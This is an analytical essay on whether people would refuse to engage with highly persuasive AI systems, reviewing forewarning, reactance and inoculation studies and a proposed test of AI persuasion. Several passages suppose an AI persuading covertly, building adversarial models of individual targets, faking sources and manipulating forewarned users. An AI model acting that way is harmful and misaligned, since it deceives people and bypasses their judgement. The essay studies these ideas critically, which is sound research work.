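# Would rational audiences refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI systems?

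## The claim that people would refuse to listen, and the terms it uses

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe, want or do. Most research on it studies chatbots built on large language models, which are programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can hold a conversation on almost any subject. A chatbot can argue for a tax, a brand of shoes or a conspiracy theory, and can keep answering objections for as long as the other person raises them.

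Much of the worry about persuasive AI systems is that they may become extremely good at persuasion. One reply, the refusal claim, is that such skill would defeat itself, because sensible people would not talk to a system they knew could talk them into nearly anything. The concealment claim builds on the refusal claim. If people turn away from a persuader they recognise, then a capable persuader has to work covertly and closely study each person it wants to persuade.

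Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, made a cautious version of the refusal claim in the Hear This Idea podcast episode *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*. Williams argued that people strongly resist being manipulated, so if they learn that others are using language models to persuade them, they might become very reluctant to engage with such systems. Experimental results might then fail to carry over to ordinary life. Williams was predicting how people would react, whereas the full refusal claim also holds that refusing is rational, which requires an argument.

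### The argument, premise by premise

1. The source can make many conclusions convincing, whether or not they are true.
2. So finding its case convincing is weak evidence that the conclusion is true.
3. So listening to it has an expected cost, because the listener may come away with false beliefs and act on them.
4. So a sensible person who knows this declines to listen.

There is some evidence for premise 1. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs and other work in which it persuaded people to drop them. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025), an AI research newsletter, reports an experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet model was better than humans at leading people to both correct and false answers. So AI can persuade people in both directions, but it is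 a further claim that it does so equally well, and premise 2 depends on how close to equal it is.

The clearest case for premise 2 comes from an essay that isn't about AI, *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, by Scott Alexander of the blog Slate Star Codex. When young, Alexander read the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and found his theory obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several rounds. He escaped this cycle by reading other cranks, who were nearly as convincing and whose theories contradicted one another. They could not all be right, so his feeling of conviction was weak evidence in that field. He concluded that if false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones, he should ignore how convincing an argument sounds and keep the opinion he started with.

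Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief on new evidence, shows how this works:

odds after = odds before × (chance that the source convinces me if the claim is true ÷ chance that it convinces me if the claim is false)

A more persuasive advocate can be less informative. In an example with invented numbers, a listener thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false. A middling advocate convinces this listener 60 percent of the time when the claim is true and 20 percent of the time when it is false. The listener is three times as likely to be convinced when the claim is true, so a convinced listener should put its probability at 75 percent. A brilliant advocate succeeds 95 percent of the time when the claim is true and 90 percent when it is false. The listener is now barely more likely to be convinced when the claim is true, so a convinced listener should move only from 50 percent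 to about 51.

The two chances also depend on what the source chooses to argue for, which premise 1 leaves out. A good surgeon could probably talk most patients into a useless operation, but patients listen anyway because they think surgeons seldom want to do this. How a source is likely to use its persuasive ability matters more than the ability itself, and a listener with good reason to trust the source's aims can learn a great deal from it even if it is very persuasive.

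Premise 3 has a different weakness. If the listener follows the formula and gives the brilliant advocate's case almost no weight, he loses only an hour by listening. Alexander describes doing this himself. He would rather not hear a clever new theory of the Bronze Age, but if someone insists, he will nod, agree that it makes complete sense, and not change his mind. For listening to do real damage, people must expect to give the argument more weight than it deserves even though they know better. The sensible person of premise 4 therefore has to be rational enough to foresee a weakness that he can't correct for in the moment. That is coherent, and it is why some people keep no cigarettes in the house, but it means the refusal claim is about people with a particular flaw rather than rational audiences in general.

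Even if listening does some harm, premise 4 follows only if the harm outweighs what the listener gains. Persuasive sources also provide facts, help and company. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, point out that people willingly submit to persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. Alexander refuses only notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he grants that the people who never learn to refuse are the ones who can discover that a belief nobody questions is wrong. Theorists have also built formal models of when a rational listener gains from hearing a persuader.

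Listeners who know that a source is skilled could also set a higher bar for its arguments and keep listening. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib in 2019, advised comparing each argument with what one would have expected from a person of that ability. By this rule, a mediocre argument from a brilliant friend should lower one's belief in the claim, since if even the friend can do no better, there is probably little to be said for it. A reader, Kevin Jackson, objected that the rule would make the most brilliant people the least able to convince anyone. This is a version of the self-defeat idea in which the persuader keeps its audience but loses its influence.

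The concealment claim needs two more steps:

5. A persuader achieves nothing with people who decline to listen.
6. So a capable persuader has to hide what it is doing, and needs an adversarial model of the target in order to do so.

Step 6 assumes that nearly everyone who recognises the persuader declines. If only a third do, an open persuader can still try to influence the rest. Step 6 also leaves out the option of earning trust openly, which Williams thinks is how anyone influences people on a large scale. On this view, the persuader builds a reputation and loses it when others expose a deception. Finally, the step links covertness with knowledge of the individual, though either can easily occur without the other. An advertisement with a secret sponsor may rest on no knowledge of any particular reader, while a good shop assistant sizes up each customer and openly wants a sale.

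### What people know about the persuader

"Knowing that an AI is highly persuasive" can mean at least four things:

- knowing that the source is an AI;
- knowing that it intends to persuade;
- knowing that it is good at persuading;
- knowing its tactics.

People can know any of these things without knowing the others. Someone who knows that a customer-service window is a chatbot may not know that it has instructions to sell an upgrade. Everyone knows that a telephone salesman wants to persuade them, but this doesn't tell them that he is skilled, and most telephone salesmen aren't. The refusal argument requires people to know that the source is skilled, because premise 1 is about what the source can do. It also requires them to know that the source intends to persuade them, since a gifted arguer who is only giving directions is no threat.

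Experiments have mostly told people about other items on the list. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk with the same persuasive chatbot about a policy. Some saw no label, some saw a label stating that the content was AI-generated, and others saw that label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, which gave the side it would take, its method and an order to hide its goal. This design separates knowing that the chatbot is an AI from knowing the rest, but it combines intent with tactics, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that they cannot say which part made the difference. They don't describe the label as including how often the chatbot succeeds. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) compares two warnings about intent. One explained in general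 terms that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and the other added which side this chatbot would argue. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested disclosure of tactics alone. They told people when a political advertisement matched their personality, and the matched advertisements kept an advantage.

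What people know is also separate from whether they engage, meaning that they start the exchange or stay in it, and from whether the exchange then moves them, meaning that it changes their views or decisions. The refusal claim is about engagement. Most experiments measure movement among people whom the researchers have paid to engage. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, for example, required at least two rounds of chat, and they note that their design cannot show whether a disclosure would keep people away. Researchers also cannot infer movement from scepticism. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on decisions, participants who thought the advice less correct moved further towards it.

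### Definitions

El-Sayed and colleagues use *persuasion* for any influence on belief or action that a person could in theory resist, which excludes force and threats. The term covers both *rational persuasion*, which relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and *manipulation*, which deceives people or bypasses their judgement, for instance by exploiting a known bias. A single conversation can contain both, as when a fitness coach cites good medical studies and then shames the client about their body.

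Researchers disagree about whether manipulation has to be hidden. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, define it as covert. El-Sayed and colleagues note that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples, and their own working definition of manipulative AI output does not mention covertness. If manipulation is covert by definition, then "capable manipulation must be covert" is trivially true. But the concealment claim is about persuasion of every kind, so evidence can count against it.

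*Forewarning* means telling people before a message that it is coming, what side it takes, or that it is meant to persuade them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of a chatbot that adapts to hidden readings from the user's body, notes that forewarning can prompt people to argue back. One possible reason is *reactance*, the motive to restore a freedom that feels threatened, which often appears as anger and counterarguing. The term goes back to the psychologist Jack Brehm's work in 1966. Another possible reason is *persuasion knowledge*, which is what people know about persuaders' aims and tactics and how to cope with them. In the standard model, published by Marian Friestad and Peter Wright in 1994, people reinterpret a message once they recognise the tactic behind it.

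*Inoculation* goes further than a warning by exposing people to a weakened form of an argument or technique, together with its refutation, in the hope that they will resist the full-strength version later. Williams doubts that it can work against misinformation in general, because misleading claims have no reliable surface features that people could learn to spot.

A *target model* is a persuader's representation of one person's beliefs, traits and weak points, which the persuader uses to choose what to say. It might record that a man distrusts banks, worries about his mother's health and prefers figures to stories. Jones and Bergen point out that a chatbot does not need these facts beforehand, since it can ask questions and remember the answers.

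### How the experiments measure attitude change

In the usual design, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100, have a conversation, and rate it again. Suppose 200 people rate a proposed congestion charge, and the average is 50. Half of them then chat with a bot that argues for the charge and end at 60. The other half, the control group, chat with a bot about gardening and end at 52. The first group rose by 10 points, but 2 of those points would have come anyway, so the persuasive effect is 8 points. Researchers often divide the effect by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread. If that is 25 points, the effect is 8 ÷ 25, or 0.32 standard deviations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr report one difference as both 6.77 points and 0.25 standard deviations, which implies a standard deviation of about 27 points.

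An average shift of 8 points could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that one person in five moved by 40, so it is not the same as 8 people in a hundred changing sides.

The studies use different control groups, so their results measure different things. Hackenburg and colleagues compare their persuaders with a chat about a neutral, non-political topic, so their figures measure persuasion itself. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's control group talked to the persuasive chatbot without any label, so a comparison with that group measures the effect of the label. Before-and-after change on its own is less trustworthy. In the AI literacy study, the chatbot argued against each participant's starting opinion, except for people near the middle of the scale, for whom the chatbot's side was chosen at random. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one the next time regardless of what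 happens in between, and some of that drift will look like persuasion. The study therefore relies on the difference between warned and unwarned groups.

None of this captures refusal. In the congestion charge example, suppose that 100 further people receive a warning and 40 of them leave before the chat. The 60 people who stay end at 60 points, the same as the unwarned group, so anyone who looks only at them will conclude that the warning did nothing. But if the 40 who left ended at 52, like the control group, the effect over all 100 people has dropped from 8 points to 4.8.

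People also risk little by giving these ratings. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor complained that subjects in many persuasion tests have nothing to lose, or at most something like a £20 bonus forfeited to charity, so the tests reveal little about whether an AI could get people to act against their own interests.

### Barnes's test of highly competent persuasion

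In 2021 the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes proposed a much harder test. An ordinary person from an industrialised society is told that they are about to talk to an AI with a simulated face, that it can produce fake but realistic pictures and video, and that it may be lying or trying to manipulate them. They then talk to it for as long as they like, while it shows them any fake sources it likes. The AI counts as a highly competent persuader if there is about an even chance that the person ends up trusting it over other sources of information, and would keep choosing it over those sources for the next few days, unless another system talks them out of it.

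Barnes compared this with a milder standard, in which a companion bot comes to sway someone's opinions over some months about as much as a charismatic partner would. The description of this standard mentions no warning. She thought evolution gave a reason to expect the harder test to be difficult to meet, because creatures that let untrusted strangers change their important decisions after a short talk would not have done well. Williams makes a similar point about what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the habit of checking what others tell us against what we already believe and how far we trust them.

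The harder test bears on both claims because its listeners have what should protect them, according to the refusal argument. They know that the source is an AI, that it may mean to manipulate them, and roughly how it might do so, and they can leave at any moment. An AI that passed would have won over half of a forewarned public without hiding what it was. That would be strong evidence against the refusal claim as a prediction about people, though someone could still maintain that the half who stayed had been foolish. It would be weaker evidence against the concealment claim, since the AI may still lie about particulars, and Barnes's test leaves open whether the AI needs a target model to succeed.

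If the AI failed to persuade people, the result would be harder to interpret. Someone who leaves after a minute and someone who listens for three hours and remains unconvinced both count against the AI, though only the first has refused to listen. The refusal claim also assumes people know that the AI usually succeeds in manipulating them, but the warning mentions only that it may try. To test the claim in full, an experimenter would have to add this information to the warning, let people decline before the conversation starts, and record when the others leave.

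## Forewarning and reactance since 1961

Psychologists have been warning audiences about persuasive messages for more than sixty years, mostly to find out whether the warning makes people harder to persuade. Allyn and Festinger (1961), in *The effectiveness of unanticipated persuasive communications*, gave high school students a forceful talk in favour of a tough policy towards young drivers. They told one group the speaker's view beforehand and asked the other to judge the speaker's personality, so the second group had no reason to expect an attack on their opinions. The warned students changed their minds less than the others.

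*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003), which later pooled more than forty warning experiments, puts the gap between the two groups at 0.51 standard deviations. That would be about 13 points in the congestion charge example, where the standard deviation was 25 points. The gap was 0.90 among students who said that the issue mattered to them personally and 0.23 among the rest. The 0.23 gap is too small to tell apart from chance in groups of 25 and 30.

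However, the two groups differed in more than the warning. The unwarned students were judging a stranger's personality, which may have left them less attention for disputing the talk. This distraction may explain some of the gap between the groups.

Allyn and Festinger's own explanation relied on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their ideas conflict. A listener who expects an unwelcome argument feels "hesitancy, suspicion, and perhaps some hostility", and the easiest way to end the discomfort is to reject the argument.

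### Eavesdropping on a persuader

In 1962 Leon Festinger and Elaine Walster tested how listeners respond when they believe that nobody is trying to persuade them. Stanford students touring the psychology laboratory tried "blind listening", supposedly a technique for studying groups, by listening to graduate students talk in another room. Half the visitors believed that the graduate students knew they had an audience, while the rest believed that they were eavesdropping.

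All the students heard the same six-minute tape, on which speakers called the link between smoking and lung cancer a misconception, cited studies that did not exist, and suggested that smoking might do some good by relieving tension. A week later, during a regular class, a different experimenter gave them a medical survey supposedly from the National Institutes of Health, with four questions about smoking and cancer. The students who thought they had eavesdropped had moved further towards the view on the tape than the others.

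This is early support for a modest version of the concealment claim, that a persuader can gain influence when the audience sees no aim behind the words. But the experiment compared two degrees of success, so it gives no reason to think that persuasion must fail when listeners believe the speaker knows they are there. Everyone also heard the same tape, so the hidden persuader did not need a model of its target. And the effect depends on the speaker seeming unaware of the listener, which is hard to reproduce when a source is talking directly to the person it wants to persuade.

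### Why a warning might work

If warned people resist by preparing their arguments, more time to prepare should help them. Jonathan Freedman and David Sears tested this in 1965 by varying how far ahead they warned high school students of another talk about limiting teenage driving.

Wood and Quinn compared the warned students with students who heard no talk. Warned students who heard the talk straight after the warning ended up 0.16 standard deviations closer to the speaker's view, and those who first filled in a short questionnaire and waited some minutes ended up 0.09 closer. Both differences could be due to chance, so on this measure the talk barely moved the warned students, and the delay made little visible difference. The evidence for delay is stronger when this experiment is pooled with two others on topics that mattered to the participants. Across the three, waiting 2 to 10 minutes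 lowered persuasion by a further 0.34 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn found no general benefit from delay in the rest of the literature, and concluded that it gives people time to think but does not motivate them to.

Researchers had meanwhile been using the word "forewarning" for two things. A warning of topic and position tells people what the speaker will argue, such as that bus fares should go up. It should work by giving them time to collect objections and remember why they hold their present view. A warning of persuasive intent tells people that the speaker means to change their minds. People who receive only this warning don't know what to object to, so it should work by making them want to resist whatever the speaker argues.

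Hass and Grady (1975), in *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, compared warnings of intent with warnings of topic and position, given either 10 minutes before the message or immediately before it. The warning of intent reduced persuasion at both times. The warning of topic and position reduced it only after the delay, as one would expect if people need time to think of objections. A warning that gave the topic but not the speaker's position also worked after a delay, perhaps because people can rehearse their own opinion without knowing the speaker's.

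This result does not fit well with Allyn and Festinger's. They told students the speaker's position, with no delay before the speech that Wood and Quinn could find, and the students still resisted. One possible explanation is that the personality task made the unwarned students unusually easy to persuade.

In two experiments published in 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo studied the objections people form after a warning. They told college students that an expert would argue for an unwelcome proposal, such as a compulsory examination before graduation, and had them write down their thoughts before the message arrived. The students were already arguing against the proposal and in favour of their own view. Wood and Quinn calculate that after the message these students were about 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than students who had received neither a warning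 nor a message.

The writing task may have caused part of this. People think harder when a researcher asks for their thoughts, and across the literature resistance tends to be stronger when participants list them. So the experiments show that counterarguing can protect people, but they are less informative about how much people counterargue unprompted.

In 1979 Petty and Cacioppo tested whether students were harder to persuade when warned that a message was intended to persuade them. The students heard an argument for a university policy that would start either soon enough to affect them or years later. Warned students were less persuaded than unwarned ones by 0.17 standard deviations when the policy was distant and by 1.32, or 33 points on the congestion charge scale, when it would affect them. The 1.32 effect is one of the largest in this literature, but it comes from groups of 20 and 21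 students, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.64 to 1.99.

### Reactance

The usual account of why people want to resist is Jack Brehm's four-step theory of reactance. *Resistance and Persuasion* (Knowles and Linn, 2004) introduces reactance as a form of resistance that comes from outside the person, because it arises only when someone applies pressure.

1. A person believes that they are free to do something or to hold some opinion.
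2. Someone threatens that freedom, for instance with a ban, a demand or a hard sell.
3. The threat produces an uncomfortable state of arousal, which is the reactance itself.
4. The person tries to restore the freedom. They may do what someone has forbidden, or simply want it more than before.

In persuasion, the freedom at stake is the freedom to make up one's own mind. A student with no settled view on examinations hears that the next speech is designed to change her attitude. She feels that someone is trying to take a choice away from her, and she can prove that it is still hers by disagreeing. She can do this without knowing anything about the topic, which is why the theory fits warnings of intent so well.

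According to Knowles and Linn, reactance grows with the number and importance of the freedoms at stake, and arbitrary, blatant and demanding requests provoke more of it than legitimate and delicate ones. Later work by Brehm and Kathleen Fuegen complicates this account, since weak threats apparently fail to produce reactance and very strong ones overcome it.

Reactance theory is a poor foundation for the claim that rational audiences would refuse to engage with highly persuasive AI systems, although the two look alike. The claim is that people would turn away from a persuader because it is skilled. Reactance is a response to feeling pushed, and a highly skilled persuader may push less noticeably than a clumsy one. A reactant listener also isn't weighing the risk of ending up with a false belief, and may reject good advice because of its tone. If people did avoid a persuasive AI out of reactance,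 the prediction would be right, but the claim that they were being rational would still need a separate defence. The theory also allows for the opposite result, because sternly telling people not to talk to such a system threatens their freedom to do so and could make the conversation more attractive.

Reactance is also difficult to observe. For decades, researchers mostly inferred it when warned people changed their opinions less, though silent counterarguing could also explain that result. One exception was a 1986 experiment by Fukada, in which people warned of persuasive intent reported, before the message, more concern about someone manipulating their opinions.

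James Dillard and Lijiang Shen proposed a more direct measure in 2005. People read a health message, rate how angry or irritated it made them, and write down what they thought while reading, and researchers count the negative thoughts. Dillard and Shen argued that reactance is the combination of the anger and the negative thoughts, which are too intertwined for either to work as a measure alone. Stephen Rains compared the rival models in a 2013 meta-analysis, which statistically pooled many studies, and he also favoured the combined one. This makes reactance measurable, but it blurs the line between the two explanations of forewarning, because counterarguing, which was supposed to be the alternative to reactance, becomes one of its two components.

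### Agreement before the message

By the end of the 1960s, warning experiments had produced inconsistent results. William McGuire, better known for the method of refuting weakened arguments in advance, called the effect of intent warnings "frustratingly elusive". Much of the inconsistency came from when researchers measured attitudes. Some measured them after the message, and others after the warning but before the message. Wood and Quinn analysed the two sets separately and found effects in opposite directions.

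In 20 studies that measured attitudes before the message, people who had received a warning had already moved towards the speaker's position by an average of 0.37 standard deviations. McGuire and Millman suggested in 1965 that people who expect to lose an argument can avoid feeling gullible by adopting the speaker's position beforehand, because the speaker then hasn't persuaded them.

The details fit this explanation fairly well. People moved by 0.71 standard deviations when they expected to hear an expert and hardly at all when they expected someone like themselves, although only three studies tested the second case. They moved by 0.44 when the warning described the message as highly persuasive and by 0.27 when it left this unclear. They moved by 0.88 when the warning reported that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive and by 0.34 when the experimenter only said that it was.

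These figures bear closely on the refusal claim, which is about people who know that a source is good at persuading. In nine of the 20 studies, researchers told people something similar, that the message was highly persuasive, and on average those people moved toward its position before receiving it. The description may not explain all of this shift, because the same experiments tended to combine a persuasive message with an expert speaker and a factual topic. But they give no evidence that a reputation for persuasiveness makes people more resistant.

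It can also be rational to shift toward a message before hearing it. If an expert is about to make an excellent case for a claim, the claim is probably more likely to be true than one had thought, so a rational listener who expects to be convinced should already be partly convinced. Wood and Quinn give two reasons to doubt that this explains the early shift. In seven studies, the experimenters announced that they had cancelled the message, and the difference between warned and unwarned people then fell to 0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero. People who had shifted because a strong case existed should have kept their new attitudes, since cancelling the message did not weaken that evidence. Two research teams also told some people about a message they would not have to hear themselves, and these people's attitudes did not change significantly, so the shift depended on expecting to face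 the persuader.

Early agreement also occurred only on topics people cared little about. Three experiments varied the topic's importance, and on important topics people moved 0.31 standard deviations away from the position they were about to hear.

### Resistance after the message

Once people had heard the message, the warning made them less persuaded by it, as most people would expect. Wood and Quinn found 17 studies that compared warned listeners with listeners who received the same message without a warning. The warned listeners were less persuaded by 0.38 standard deviations on average, and they were less persuaded in 14 of the 17 studies. An earlier meta-analysis of 12 studies by William Benoit found an effect of almost exactly the same size.

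The average combines very different effects for different topics. Six experiments varied how much the topic mattered to the audience. The warning reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on important topics and by 0.01 on unimportant ones. A warning on its own seems to have very little effect on someone who has no stake in the topic.

A warning also does little for someone who is busy. In three experiments the researchers kept people occupied with another task between the warning and the message, and the protective effect vanished. This suggests that a warning protects people only if they can think about the issue before the message arrives.

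Warnings of intent performed no better than warnings of topic and position. The reductions were 0.45 standard deviations for intent alone, 0.42 for topic and position, and 0.39 for warnings that gave all three. Wood and Quinn treat this as evidence against reactance, which should be strongest when the speaker openly admits to wanting to change people's minds. The comparison is rough, because the reductions in the studies of topic and position ranged from zero to 1.57 standard deviations, and hardly any study checked whether participants felt a threat to their freedom. Wood and Quinn accept that the question needs better experiments.

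Measuring how much persuasion survives a warning requires comparing warned listeners with people who heard no message. In the seven studies that allow this comparison, warned listeners were still 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position on average. Five of the seven also had a group that heard the message without a warning: Fukada, Hass and Grady, Hollander (1974), and the first experiments of Dean and colleagues (1971) and Romero and colleagues (1996). The table gives both comparisons in standard deviations, as Wood and Quinn calculated them. A plus sign means closer to the speaker's position.

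| Experiment | Warned listeners compared with unwarned listeners | Warned listeners compared with people who heard nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Dean and colleagues | −0.42 | −0.81 |
| Hollander | +0.32 | +0.67 |
| Hass and Grady | −0.41 | +0.78 |
| Fukada | −0.54 | +0.85 |
| Romero and colleagues | −0.69 | +0.29 |

In Fukada's experiment, as is typical, the warning weakened persuasion but did not eliminate it. The warned group moved by 0.85 and ended 0.54 short of the unwarned group, which must therefore have moved by about 1.4, so the warning removed roughly two fifths of the effect. The same calculation gives a reduction of about a third in Hass and Grady's experiment and about 70 percent in that of Romero and colleagues. In the experiment by Dean and colleagues, the warned listeners ended up further from the speaker's position than people who had heard nothing. In Hollander's experiment,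 students heard an appeal about joining the Peace Corps, and the warned ones were if anything more persuaded than the unwarned ones. Hollander thought the topic meant too little to them to provoke resistance.

The average of 0.21 is fragile because the results vary so much. It is clearly above zero for these seven studies alone, but if one treats them as a sample of all the experiments researchers might have run, the plausible range is −0.15 to 0.61, which includes no persuasion. A safer conclusion is that warnings usually remove a substantial part of a message's effect, though in several experiments a good deal remained.

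One sign that people became harder to persuade over the period is that warnings reduced persuasion more in later studies. The effect grew by around 0.015 standard deviations per year, which would add up to about half a standard deviation between the early 1960s and the mid-1990s. But the trend comes from only 17 studies, by different researchers using different methods, and attitudes measured before the message show no similar trend, so it would be unwise to extend it to the present.

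### Whether the resistance was rational

A sensible listener who learns that someone wants to persuade them should become more resistant to bad arguments but stay open to good ones. Knowles and Linn call this kind of resistance scrutiny and distinguish it from reactance and general distrust. In work by Brad Sagarin and Robert Cialdini included in their book, people who had learned to resist illegitimate sources became more open to legitimate ones, so this sort of discrimination is possible.

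Ordinary warnings do not seem to make people much better at telling strong arguments from weak ones. Wood and Quinn found no significant link between the strength of a message's arguments and the effect of the warning, though with so few studies they could easily have missed one. They also describe warned people's thinking as biased, because people build up the view they already hold and look for faults in the other one. This bias will protect a smoker from the true claim that smoking is harmful just as effectively as it will protect someone else from the false claim that it is harmless.

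This slightly weakens one premise of the refusal claim and supports another. People who know that a persuader is coming can reduce its influence while continuing to listen, so listening is less risky for them than the argument implies. But the reduction is only partial and depends on effort and interest, so people who know they will be tired, distracted or bored do have a reason to stay away.

### People who had no way out

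These experiments could not record people staying away from the message. The researchers gave the warning, delivered the message within 15 minutes, and measured the attitudes of those who had heard it. Most of the audiences were school or college students in the middle of a session. Wood and Quinn classified the studies by the wording of the warning, the speaker, the topic, the delay and many other features, but they do not list whether people could decline the message.

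Avoiding a message, which psychologists have long called selective exposure, is also a form of resistance, but research on forewarning has concentrated on counterarguing. Valli and Nai (2022) complain that research on resistance in general has the same focus, and that psychologists have probably underestimated the other strategies as a result. They consider eight of them.

The cancelled messages are the closest this literature comes to studying listeners who leave. Participants who expected a persuasive message but never heard it ended up with about the same opinions as people who had received no warning. This gives some support to the assumption, in the congestion charge example, that people who walk out end up with the same opinions as the control group. But the experimenter made the decision for these participants, and people who choose to leave may differ from them.

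We also can't tell how the averages would have changed if people had been free to leave. Nearly all of the resistance came from people who cared about the topic. They might be the most likely to leave when they hear that someone wants to change their minds, or the most eager to stay and argue. If they left, the averages for those who stayed would understate the warning's effect.

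## Inoculation against persuasion since 1961

People who are only warned about a coming argument have to think of their own replies. In 1961 William McGuire and Demetrios Papageorgis tried giving people the replies in advance. They tested this on "cultural truisms", beliefs that nearly everyone in a society holds and hardly anyone hears disputed, such as that people should brush their teeth after every meal.

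McGuire expected truisms to be unusually easy to overturn. He thought that people mostly protect their beliefs by avoiding opposing arguments, so they stay confident but get no practice in answering objections. He compared such a person to someone raised in a germ-free environment, who has no resistance to infection. A vaccine builds resistance by exposing the body to a weakened virus, and McGuire hoped that exposing people to weakened arguments against a belief would similarly help them defend it.

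### The experiments on health beliefs

McGuire and Papageorgis compared two ways of defending a belief. A supportive defence gives reasons for the belief, while a refutational defence mentions some arguments against it and rebuts them. A few days later, the participants read a strong attack on the belief. Those who had received the refutational defence changed their minds less than those who had received the supportive defence or no defence.

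McGuire (1961), in *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs*, described in more detail a companion experiment with 168 students at the University of Illinois, who thought they were helping to develop a test of analytic thinking. One of the four beliefs was that everyone should see a doctor at least once a year. The supportive essay argued that check-ups catch illnesses early. The refutational essay raised objections, such as that yearly visits would swamp medical facilities, and answered them. The attack claimed that modern research was beginning to cast doubt on the belief, and developed two objections at length. Each text was about 600 words, and the students read them all in one session.

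The students then rated their beliefs on a 15-point scale. Beliefs that McGuire had neither defended nor attacked averaged 12.44, and beliefs that he had attacked without a defence averaged 9.94, so the attack alone lowered the average rating by 2.50 points. The table gives the averages when a defence came before the attack.

| Defence | Attack repeats the refuted objections | Attack uses new objections |
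|---|---|---|
| Supportive only | – | 10.54 |
| Refutational only | 12.16 | 9.96 |
| Both | 11.51 | 11.25 |

Refuting the same objections in advance prevented almost nine tenths of the damage to people's beliefs. The supportive essay prevented about a quarter, which could be due to chance. Yet among beliefs that McGuire did not attack, those with only a supportive essay were the strongest, at 13.48. People's confidence in a belief is therefore a poor guide to how much an argument will weaken it.

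The refutational essay gave no protection against new objections unless students also read the supportive essay. This is a serious weakness if the persuader is an AI that can always produce another argument. However, two earlier studies had found considerable protection against new objections when two days or a week passed between the defence and the attack. McGuire suggested that people learn from the refutation that their belief is vulnerable, and then need time to find support for it.

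Fransen, Mollen and colleagues (2023), in *Sixty Years Later*, repeated the original experiment with 679 Dutch students, using the beliefs that antibiotics have been very important and that investing in education matters. The students rated the beliefs after reading a defence, and again after reading an attack two to seven days later. Their ratings fell by 2.22 points with no defence, 2.40 with a supportive defence and 1.40 with a refutational one. Inoculation with a refutational defence therefore reduced the attack's effect by a little over a third.

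That may slightly overstate the benefit. The inoculated students, who had just read objections, began at 12.91, compared with 13.13 for students who had read nothing, so the 0.82-point difference between the two drops left them 0.60 points ahead after the attack. The benefit over no defence was clear only for education. It could have been due to chance for antibiotics, where the essays were sixty years old.

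### Threat and refutation

In the standard theory, inoculation has two ingredients. The first is threat, the realisation that one's belief is open to attack, which motivates people to defend it. An explicit warning or an unexpected objection can produce this realisation. The second is refutation, which gives people answers to objections and shows them how to construct more.

In 2010 John Banas and Stephen Rains pooled 54 tests of inoculation. Inoculation outperformed no treatment by about 0.43 standard deviations and supportive messages by about 0.22, which would be about 11 and 5.5 points in the congestion charge example. The comparison with supportive messages matters because people might resist an attack simply from having recently read something on their own side. Fransen and colleagues note that only about half of the studies included this comparison.

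The meta-analysis gave less support to the theory of why inoculation works. Banas and Rains found no significant link between the amount of threat and the amount of resistance, perhaps because almost any inoculation message creates enough threat that adding more makes little difference. They also found no sign that protection first grows and then fades, as McGuire's account predicts. But inoculation protected people about as well against new objections as against those it had refuted, which is more encouraging than McGuire's single-session result.

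### Teaching techniques instead of arguments

Because nobody can refute every misleading argument in advance, Jon Roozenbeek and Sander van der Linden, psychologists at the University of Cambridge, focused on the techniques that many such arguments share. In their browser game *Bad News*, the player runs a fake news operation and gains followers by impersonating experts, stirring up anger and spreading conspiracy theories. In a 2019 study of about 15,000 players, participants rated misleading headlines as less reliable after playing than before. The study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from rating headlines twice.

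In 2022 Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues tested five short videos about manipulation techniques such as scapegoating and false choices between two options. In six randomised experiments with 6,464 people, the videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques. The researchers also ran videos as advertisements on YouTube and put a test question to 22,632 users. Those who had seen a video answered correctly about 5 percentage points more often, a small gain but one measured outside a laboratory.

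The benefits fade, though estimates of how quickly differ. *Meta-Analysis Of Solutions To Wide-Spread Misinformation* (Hammel, 2025) reports that resistance almost always declines about two weeks after inoculation. In experiments on *Bad News* published in 2021, Rakoen Maertens and colleagues found that the effect lasted at least three months when they tested players regularly. Without those tests, they could no longer detect it after two months. The tests apparently reminded people of what they had learned, so occasional refreshers might prolong the protection.

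Fransen and colleagues doubt that teaching people about manipulation techniques works the same way as McGuire's method, which uses refutations to strengthen a belief that someone already holds. A lesson on scapegoating may help people recognise a manipulative message, but the message can still influence them if they know it is misleading. Success at labelling headlines is therefore weak evidence that people will resist a persuader on a subject they care about.

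### Better judgement or more suspicion

Another objection is that training may simply make people suspicious of everything. A person who calls every headline fake will catch every fake one, so researchers also have to show people honest messages to find out whether their judgement has improved.

Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, uses two numbers. The hit rate is the share of manipulative messages that a person flags as manipulative. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest messages that the person wrongly flags. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines them:

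d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling the two kinds of message apart.

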